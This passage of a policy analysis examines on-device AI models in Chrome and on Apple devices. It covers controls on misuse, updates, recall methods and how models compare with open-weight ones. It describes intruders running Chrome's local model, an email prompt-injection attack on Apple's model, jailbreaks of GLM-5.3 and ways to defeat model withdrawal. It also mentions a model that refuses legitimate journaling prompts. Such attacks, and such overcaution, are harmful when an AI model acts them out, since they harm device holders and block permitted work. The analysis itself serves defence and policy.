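| Switch in Chrome's settings | No effect on an owner who wants the model | Stops it | Probably little help, since the intruder has the user's access |
| Company policy that disables the model | Stops employees who cannot change the policy | Stops it | Stops use of this model without administrator access |
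| Permission for each site | No effect | Stops it if the user refuses | No effect |
| Visible sign that the model is running | No effect | Lets the user notice and leave | Helps only if somebody is looking |
| Detection software on the device | Works only if somebody else manages the computer | Little help | Catches some |
| Reports to administrators | Can expose misuse by employees | Can expose heavy use | May expose unusual use |

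Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, notes that anyone can already turn off on-device AI in Chrome's settings. However, doing so also removes features such as local scam warnings.

Companies can control the model more finely through policies, settings that an administrator applies to every computer the company manages. Fleshman and Lucas tested four that affect the model, none of which is on by default. One blocks the interfaces through which websites use the model, and Bogadi notes that this leaves Chrome's other local AI features working. Another prevents the model from being downloaded and deletes any existing copy. Each of these stopped every method the researchers tried for reaching the model. The other two restrict Chrome's developer tools, but the researchers could still reach the model with either one turned on.

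Blocking the model also stops a company's own web apps from using it. Mint Security still recommends blocking it until a particular site needs it, because the firm sees little proven benefit in letting every site run AI. Fleshman and Lucas advise people with no use for the model to disable it, and everyone else to treat it like PowerShell, a Windows tool that is useful to both administrators and intruders.

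Other browser designs require the user's permission before a website can use a local model. In the preview of Opera's WebAI, users control this permission for each site (Vargas, 2026, *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*). Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser* proposes a similar system for open-weight models, with a list of permissions that users could inspect and revoke. These permissions would address much of TrendAI's complaint, although people who see many requests may approve them without reading them.

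Detecting an intruder is harder because the model produces little evidence. A security program can detect that something read a file, but not that a language model then judged whether the file was worth stealing. Fleshman and Lucas therefore suggest watching how Chrome starts. Chrome is more suspicious when a script launches its own copy, with a separate user profile and no visible window, than when a person opens it by clicking an icon. They have not checked these signals against records from real companies. False alarms seem likely in any company that tests websites, since testing software also launches Chrome from scripts.

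Windows Defender flagged a version of the researchers' program that could take screenshots and move the mouse, because it resembled a known attack kit. It did not flag a smaller version built only for the staged operation. Defender reacted to what the program did to the computer, and neither result depended on detecting that it used a language model. If the intruder sends the stolen file over the internet, network defenders may also be able to detect the transfer.

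Fleshman and Lucas want browsers to show when the model is running, as they do for the camera and microphone, and to tell administrators which websites use it and how often. Both measures are still proposals, but Google could adopt them without changing its view of intruders. The reports to administrators would help a company notice if an unfamiliar site called the model thousands of times overnight. They would not let Google ban the site, and nobody would receive them from a privately owned laptop.

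### The privacy case for unseen use

Many users choose a local model because the provider cannot see how they use it. A patient can ask about symptoms, or a lawyer can summarise a client's papers, without creating a record that a company might have to hand to a court.

OpenAI caught the Russian operators it banned in October because it could read reports they had written for their superiors. The same access would let a provider read a journalist's notes or a trade union's plans. To find the few abusers in its logs, a provider has to keep what everyone else writes and at least have software scan it. Apple gave up the ability to do this when it built Private Cloud Compute, even though that is a hosted service.

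A provider could try to keep both benefits by having the local model examine requests and report only suspicious ones. But this would be client-side scanning, so the objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* would apply. The model would also report some innocent people, such as a novelist writing about a poisoning.

Privacy is a much weaker objection to measures that inform the device's owner. Google learns nothing from a permission prompt or a light that shows when a website is using the model. Reports to an employer do reveal something about staff, but a list of which sites used the model reveals far less than the text of the sites' requests. People who want to keep their prompts from the provider have no reason to want a website or an intruder to use their model in secret.

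## Updating and withdrawing models already on devices

A provider can change an on-device model even without seeing how people use it. On a hosted service, a correction reaches everyone at once because the provider runs every copy. An on-device model has millions of copies, which the provider has to replace over the internet, relying on software that runs on the owners' machines.

### How updates arrive

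Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano each time the browser starts. According to Google, Chrome keeps using the current model while it downloads the new one in the background, then switches without interrupting the pages that use it. Chrome also checks once a day for new supplementary files, such as adapters. Google could therefore correct a fault in one feature, such as proofreading, by sending a small adapter for the existing model. Correcting the base model requires a complete new download and a new set of matching adapters.

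Apple delivers its models in cryptographically sealed disk images, files that each hold a small file system. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) lists 23 such images on a Mac running macOS 15.5, nearly all of them for AI features and together taking up 7.2 GB. The base language model, the safety guardrail and features such as mail replies each had their own image. At start-up, the Mac checks every image against its seal, so it can reject altered ones. The images had the same build time as the system, which suggests Apple shipped them together, although it could also send one separately. Apple once used such images to deliver urgent security fixes between system releases, but ended the experiment after three months.

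Apple updates its main model through operating system releases. Its *Foundation Models updates* lists a new model in iOS 26.4 and another in iOS 27. Apple can update its safety models separately, but the filter changes described to developers in *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (Hornberger and Li, 2026) also came with those two releases.

If an app includes its own model, the developer can change the model only by releasing a new version of the app, which each user's phone then has to install. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* describes the same limit for prompts written into an app's code. For faster changes, it suggests keeping the prompts on a server, where the app can fetch the latest one when it opens and save it for offline use. The developer can also reverse a bad change from the server. A developer could keep a list of safety rules there too, which would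 make some central correction possible again while the model stays on the device.

### The unrequested download

In May 2026 Google faced complaints that Chrome was installing its AI model without asking. The dispute began with *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff on the blog That Privacy Guy. Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for automated privacy tests, and nobody had typed or clicked anything in it. A macOS log of file changes showed that Chrome created a folder for the model the next day and had the 4 GB file in place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome also registered four smaller models at the same time, for jobs such as checking the safety of text.

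Chrome requires a click before a web page can start the download, but Chrome's own features can start it without one. According to Google's documentation, if scam detection is active in a new profile, a page can also start the download just by checking whether the model is available. This exception might explain what Hanff saw.

Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that the file returned after they deleted it. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its journalist deleted the file on a Mac and it came back several minutes later. A colleague's laptop did not have the file.

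Google responded on May 6 in a statement published in Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026). The company defended the model as a way to detect scams without sending data to the cloud. It said that in February it had begun rolling out a Chrome setting that turns off and removes the model, and that "once disabled the model will no longer download or update".

Engadget pointed out that Hanff had missed this switch when he wrote that people could permanently remove the model only by changing experimental settings, using company policies or uninstalling Chrome. But the switch did not help people who deleted the file without knowing the switch existed. Malwarebytes' *Google Chrome’s silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026) mentions reports that the files could return after browser updates even when users had turned the features off. Android Authority reported that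 by August Google was warning users that deleting the files by hand would not prevent future downloads.

Hanff argues that the download broke a European rule requiring companies to get consent before storing information on someone's device. No court had tested this argument when Malwarebytes wrote about it in May. In a later post, That Privacy Guy reported that Chrome's settings page no longer included the promise that the model worked "without sending your data to Google servers". Hanff suspected that the promise was untrue, would soon become untrue, or worried Google's lawyers. The change of wording alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Google made much the same promise in a statement to journalists that week.

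Google has more control than the phrase "the user has the model" suggests. It decided which computers received the model and which version they got, and Chrome restored the file after people deleted it. Google's documentation describes no setting that lets users keep the model but refuse updates. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer confirmed that app developers can neither keep an app on one version of Apple's model nor look up which version a device has.

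This control lasts only while the owner uses the model through the provider's software. Hanff noted that on a Mac, the weights file belongs to the user's own account. Ordinary users had trouble removing Gemini Nano, but they can easily keep an old version by copying the file to another folder before the next update.

### How long updates take

A repair can take months to reach users. About five months after RSAC reported an attack on Apple's on-device model, Apple released a repair in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which each owner then had to install. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* urged people with earlier versions to upgrade as soon as they could.

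In early June 2026, nearly nine months after its first release, iOS 26 was on 86% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years and 79% of all iPhones, according to Apple figures in iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall* (2026). These figures include phones running iOS 26 without the 26.4 update, so at least 14% of the recent phones lacked the repair. Some of those phones can't run Apple's model and were never at risk.

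The switch to iOS 27, released in September, has also been gradual. *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* (Vaculík, 2026), an article on a Czech technology site, reports that most iPhones still had the previous generation of iOS on November 1 and that iOS 27's share was 60.7% by December 5. The site does its own tracking, so its numbers may differ from Apple's.

Chrome's model updates probably spread faster because the owner doesn't have to decide to install them. But Google has not published how many computers receive the model, and fast delivery helps only when there is a new version. On April 24, 2026, Hanff's Mac downloaded version 2025.8.8.1141. If the first three numbers are a date, Google was still sending out a model more than eight months old.

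The model's size may also discourage frequent corrections. Hanff's middle estimate is that 500 million computers receive the model, so sending each one a new 4 GB version would mean transferring 2 billion gigabytes. A hosted provider has to copy a corrected model only to its own servers.

### Flaws that harm the device holder and flaws that serve them

An update can repair a flaw that harms the device holder, such as the one RSAC's attack exploited, because the holder wants the repair. But it can't reliably repair a flaw that the holder wants to exploit, such as a way of wording requests that makes the model help with malware, because the holder can keep an old copy of the model or get one from somebody else.

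Suppose a model runs on 200 million devices, about the number that RSAC estimated could run Apple's AI features at the end of 2025. If an update reaches 95% of them, 10 million devices still have the old version. The update also doesn't change any copies of the model that people have extracted.

The update removes most of the risk from the flaw that harms device holders. Suppose an attacker sends a hostile email to 100,000 of them, all of whom use an app that passes their email to the model. If the attack works 76% of the time, as it did in RSAC's tests, it succeeds against 76,000 people before the update. Afterwards, only about 5,000 of the recipients still have the flaw, so the attack succeeds against about 3,800. The remaining 5% of the risk shrinks as more devices update. Extracted copies of the model don't add to it, because the victims' apps don't use them.

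The remaining risk might be somewhat higher in practice, because people who put off updates may also neglect other precautions, and an attacker may be able to single them out.

Now suppose the flaw helps people write malware, and 1,000 device holders are using it to do so. Of these, 900 use whatever model is on their computer, while 100 are willing to save or find an old copy. The update leaves about 45 of the 900 with the flawed model, and all of the other 100 can still use it. The total falls from 1,000 to 145, but those who remain include the most determined and probably the most skilled. Even if the update reached every device, the 100 would still have their old copies. One extracted copy could supply them all, and copies of the 2024 version of Gemini Nano were still online two years later.

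A high adoption rate is therefore good evidence that device holders are safer, but weak evidence that determined misuse has stopped.

A gap in a scam filter helps fraudsters but harms the people whose devices run the filter. If 95% of potential victims' devices have the repair, the gap works on only the other 5%, even if a fraudster has kept an old copy of the filter.

Some people have harmless reasons to avoid an update. In *Foundation Models*, another thread on Apple's forum, the developer of a journaling app complained that the model in the iOS 27 test version kept refusing legitimate prompts. The app worked without trouble on iOS 26. If the final version had the same problem, people who relied on the app might stay on iOS 26. They could then miss other fixes, because Apple delivers new models and many security fixes in the same system update.

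The provider of a hosted service avoids this problem because users can't refuse a correction, but those users also can't refuse a change that makes the model worse for them.

### Withdrawing a model

Sometimes a provider needs to stop people using a model altogether. On a hosted service it can switch the model off, but on users' devices it has to rely on one or more of these methods:

| Method | What it needs from the device | How a device holder can defeat it |
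|---|---|---|
| Remote deletion | A connection, and software that carries out the instruction | Stay offline or copy the file first |
| Refusal to run old versions | A record of the oldest permitted version that the owner cannot change | Run the old weights in other software |
| Online activation | Regular contact with a server, and weights that stay locked without its permission | Copy the weights once the device has unlocked them |
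| Expiry | A clock that the owner cannot set back, and software that stops on the right date | Remove the date check or run the weights elsewhere |

Chrome already has most of what remote deletion requires. It deletes its on-device model when disk space runs low, when a company's policy forbids the model, or when a user has not met its other conditions for 30 days. Those conditions can include how much the person uses the model and what the computer can run. Deletion can happen at any moment, even while the model is answering a prompt. Google warns web developers to expect this, so well-designed sites should also cope with a recall. Google doesn't mention safety recalls in the documentation, but it could presumably use the same mechanism for one.

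Rollback protection, which stops a device from running old versions, requires more than a seal, because an unaltered old model also passes that check. The device must also compare the model's version with a minimum that the owner can't lower. That minimum could be stored in a hardware counter that can only go up. Apple protects iOS differently. An iPhone needs approval from Apple's servers to install a version of iOS, and Apple eventually stops approving old versions. This prevents owners from going back to an old version, but it doesn't force them to install a new one.

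With online activation, a provider can stop a model by refusing to renew its access pass. An expiry date can stop the model even if the device never contacts the provider. If each copy worked for only 30 days, every device running the official software would stop using a withdrawn model within a month. By comparison, 14% of recent iPhones still lacked iOS 26 after nearly nine months. But expiry, like a weekly access pass, would also disable the model on devices that had only been offline, and an older phone that couldn't run the replacement would lose the feature permanently.

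The harm from withdrawing a faulty model depends on what the model does. Users can manage without a model that writes summaries. But withdrawing a model that detects scams before a replacement is ready leaves people with no local warnings, which may be worse than warnings that miss some scams.

Remote deletion is usually enough when the model was harming device holders, for example by exposing their private data, because they have little reason to resist. When a provider withdraws a model because people are using it to commit crimes, all four methods fail against anyone who has extracted the weights. An enclave could prevent extraction, but only if the provider used it from the start, because adding one later would protect only later models.

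A provider that discovers criminals misusing its hosted model a month after release can cut off their access, but the provider of an on-device model has to anticipate that misuse before shipping the weights.

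## How much the lost protections matter for small models

Providers have to anticipate misuse before they release an on-device model, but this is less of a burden if the model is too weak to do much harm. Most models now on phones and laptops are small, so the protections they lack may matter less than the same protections would on a large hosted model. How much the loss matters is different for the provider than for everyone else.

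### What the provider loses and what the public loses

A rival that extracts a provider's model saves the cost of training one and can study how the provider built it. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple distilled its 2026 models from Google's Gemini, meaning it trained them to imitate larger models. Anyone who copies the file from a Mac gets the product of that training without paying for it, which may make extraction worth the trouble.

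The public can lose protection from misuse. If someone uses a local model to commit a fraud that a hosted service would have stopped, the victim may never have used the model.

Copying a small model can cause a large commercial loss but little harm through misuse, or the reverse. A model that produces natural speech for an assistant could be valuable to a competitor and of little use to most criminals. NeuralHash had only 1.8 million parameters, but people who copied it could forge matches with banned images. Companies have a weaker commercial reason to prevent misuse than to protect a model's commercial value, since the harm from misuse falls on other people.

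### The argument that the public loses little

Many people would say that models this small pose little danger to the public. On-device models are too weak to help much with serious crime, and anyone can download a free open-weight model that is about as good. Someone who extracts Gemini Nano therefore gains nothing they couldn't have got from Hugging Face in a few minutes, and keeping Nano on a server would not have prevented any harm.

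Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies similar reasoning to far more capable models. The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic released only to selected users because of its skill at cyberattacks. Uren argues that free models have come close enough to the best closed ones to make such restrictions pointless. If so, restricting a model that summarises web pages should be even more pointless.

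### How weak on-device models are

In Simon's maths test, Apple's larger model came last of four but used about a third as much energy as the best open model. The test had only 20 problems, but outside measurements are still useful because Apple had published no benchmark results when it announced the model.

The result also fits Apple's guide for developers, which lists basic maths, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid". Apple recommends the model for summarising, classifying text, picking out names and other details, and creative writing. These tasks are closer than maths to what a scammer needs, so a poor maths score is better evidence that the model can't find software flaws than that it can't write a convincing email.

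Gemini Nano has similar limits. In the intrusion tests by Fleshman and Lucas, it planned badly, although it carried out plans well. A session with the model holds only 9,216 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words, so the researchers had to save intermediate results to disk. The model also could not reliably find buttons in a screenshot.

Large companies have chosen to ship these models, but a phone can already run better ones. In July 2026 the start-up PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, the smallest version takes up 3.9 GB, less than Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano.

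That version stores each weight as either +1 or −1. A group of weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, so if the scale is 0.02, every weight in the group is either 0.02 or −0.02. PrismML's figure of 1.125 bits per weight implies that 128 weights share each scale:

1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits

For 27 billion weights, this comes to about 3.8 GB. A second version, meant for laptops, also allows a weight to be zero. A weight with three possible values takes log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits, and the shared scale brings the total to 1.71 bits per weight and the file to 5.9 GB.

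PrismML tested both versions on 15 benchmarks:

| Skill | Original model | Laptop version | Phone version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using software tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Understanding images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

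The phone version kept 90% of the original's average score. The maths benchmarks include recent exams from the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, so this model is far more capable at maths than one whose maker advises against using it for arithmetic.

PrismML writes that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision", but its own table shows a drop of 14 points for the phone version. That drop would matter more than the small one in maths to someone who wants a model to operate a computer unsupervised. The scores also come from the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than seven minutes. An attacker could instead use a top gaming graphics card, which PrismML measured at up to 163 tokens a second, and generate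 them in about half a minute.

So today's on-device models are weak mainly because of what companies have chosen to ship. The hardware would allow something considerably stronger.

### Free models of the same size

Each of the main on-device models has free counterparts of about the same size. Microsoft's Aion Instruct is close in size to Apple's smaller model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, available for download since August 2025, is about as large as Apple's bigger model. Bonsai is larger still, and its licence allows nearly any use.

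The model most similar to Gemini Nano is Google's own Gemma. Google said in 2025 that Gemma 3n, a version for phones, had the same architecture as the next generation of Nano. Models of similar size and architecture can still differ in ability, and Google may train Nano better for its tasks in Chrome. For general use, though, there is little reason to extract Nano when Gemma is openly available.

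Free models are also easier to misuse, because nobody has to convert them before retraining them. Some refuse very little even before retraining. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. The developer, Z.ai, has since released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the newer model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but their finding agrees with SaferAI's about the earlier version.

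GLM-5.3 can also do far more damage than anything that ships on a phone. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. A criminal with $1,000 would do better to rent a server and run GLM-5.3 than to extract Apple's model.

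For people who want a capable general-purpose model, an extracted copy of today's on-device models adds almost nothing to what they can already download.

### When a free substitute is no help

An attacker who wants to get past a particular filter needs that filter or something very close to it. Chrome's old phishing filter was weaker by any general measure than the smallest language model, but a phisher could not have used a better free classifier to learn which phrases lowered a page's score in Chrome. Similarly, in the attacks on Android apps, public models helped mainly when an app's developer had started from them. Losing the protections of a hosted service can therefore matter for a filter even when its model is weak and free alternatives exist.

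An intruder may also prefer Gemini Nano to a better free model because, as Fleshman and Lucas point out, Nano is already on the victim's computer and comes from a trusted company. Keeping Nano's weights secret would not prevent this, since the intruder runs the model through Chrome without extracting them.

Both cases are real but limited. Filters are specialised, and makers can update them. The intruder has already broken in by other means and gains speed more than new abilities.

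### How fast on-device models are growing

On-device models may not stay weak. Apple's largest has grown from 3 billion parameters to 20 billion, but it uses only some of them at a time, so its ability has probably grown less than its size. PrismML's Bonsai uses compression to similar effect. PrismML's chief executive said in July that Apple and other companies were evaluating the technology, but he called the talks very early, and Apple did not comment (Constantin, 2026, *Apple eyes PrismML’s on-device AI for the iPhone*).

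Memory still sets a hard limit. PrismML notes that an app's model can use only about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone, and that space has to hold the model's working data as well as its weights. At 1.125 bits per weight, 6 GB would hold about 43 billion weights with no room for anything else. Beyond that limit, models on such a phone can become more capable only by loading weights from flash, as Apple does, or by getting more ability from each weight.

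### How far free models trail the best

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first matched the open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Companies may also have had stronger private models, which would make the true gap longer.

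Other estimates vary with the test. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and estimates the gap at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

In hacking, the skill that worries governments most, open-weight models trail closed ones by somewhat longer than Raschka's general figure. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down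 from six to ten months through most of 2025.

None of these figures is about phones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro as 3 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, about 250 times what an iPhone has available.

### When today's best abilities will fit on consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag still holds, such a card will be able to run models that match the best public models of December 2026 sometime between June and December 2027. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

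The data behind that estimate include a few models small enough for a phone. One is an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in May 2025, which would take about 4 GB at 4 bits per weight. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, slightly above the 60% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored seven months earlier. It scored 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. The first closed model in the data to do that well was GPT-4o, a year earlier. Compressed copies would probably score a little lower.

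Ahmad Osman gave a more cautious forecast in a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer. He expects a model that fits on a 32 GB graphics card to match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, which he places in late 2027, and calls that estimate conservative. AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed models on hacking. Adding the two periods gives a lag of roughly two years between a closed model and a matching model that runs on a gaming computer, about twice Epoch AI's upper figure.

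Phones should take longer still, since an iPhone has less than a fifth of that card's memory available for a model. A reasonable guess is that a phone will match some of today's best hosted models on narrow tests by 2028. It should take longer to match them on long tasks that use tools, where compression has reduced Bonsai's performance most. This forecast is uncertain because phones could catch up much sooner with better compression or training.

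### When local deployment becomes a safety decision

Shipping a model to devices becomes a safety decision when a modified copy would give criminals substantial help that they could not already get from a free model on hardware they can afford. People can strip out refusals, so the assessment should consider a modified copy, and it should compare that copy with free models to determine whether shipping it adds any danger.

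By this standard, releasing today's small models on devices is mostly a commercial decision. Releasing Claude Mythos Preview that way would have been different. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and say that free models caught up about five months later. In the meantime, selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If Anthropic had shipped the weights to customers' laptops, attackers could have had the same tool from the first week. This also answers part of Uren's argument, because even a five-month restriction can give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities.

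As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, no phone could have run Mythos. A dangerous on-device model is more likely to come from distilling a very strong hosted one. Google and Apple are both well placed to do this, and the resulting model could be more capable than any free model of its size.

The comparison with free models would let two companies each defend shipping a dangerous model by pointing out that the other had already done so. It is a fair way to judge how much harm one more release adds, but a poor rule for an industry deciding together what to release.

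### Safety frameworks and law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers models whose weights a company ships but does not publish. Its rules for general-purpose models apply however a company puts the model on the market, including, according to the Act's preamble, by direct download or physical copy. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only if the developer publishes the weights under a free licence, so an unpublished model inside a browser does not qualify.

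The duties to test for serious dangers and reduce them apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 20 billion parameters would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens to reach that total:

10²⁵ / (6 × 20 billion) ≈ 83 trillion

That is more than twice the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models, so phone-sized models will usually fall below the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model if it is unusually capable. This may become important for distilled models, because a small model can get much of its ability from the training of a larger one.

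Developers' safety frameworks can restrict on-device release without mentioning devices. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter standard that included measures to make the weights harder to steal. A company could hardly meet that kind of standard while sending the weights to millions of phones. Such a framework would keep the most dangerous models on servers only if the company tests the on-device version for the same dangerous abilities.

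OpenAI ran that test before it published the gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured how dangerous the resulting model was. A company that ships unpublished weights inside an operating system could do the same, since people have often extracted models from devices.
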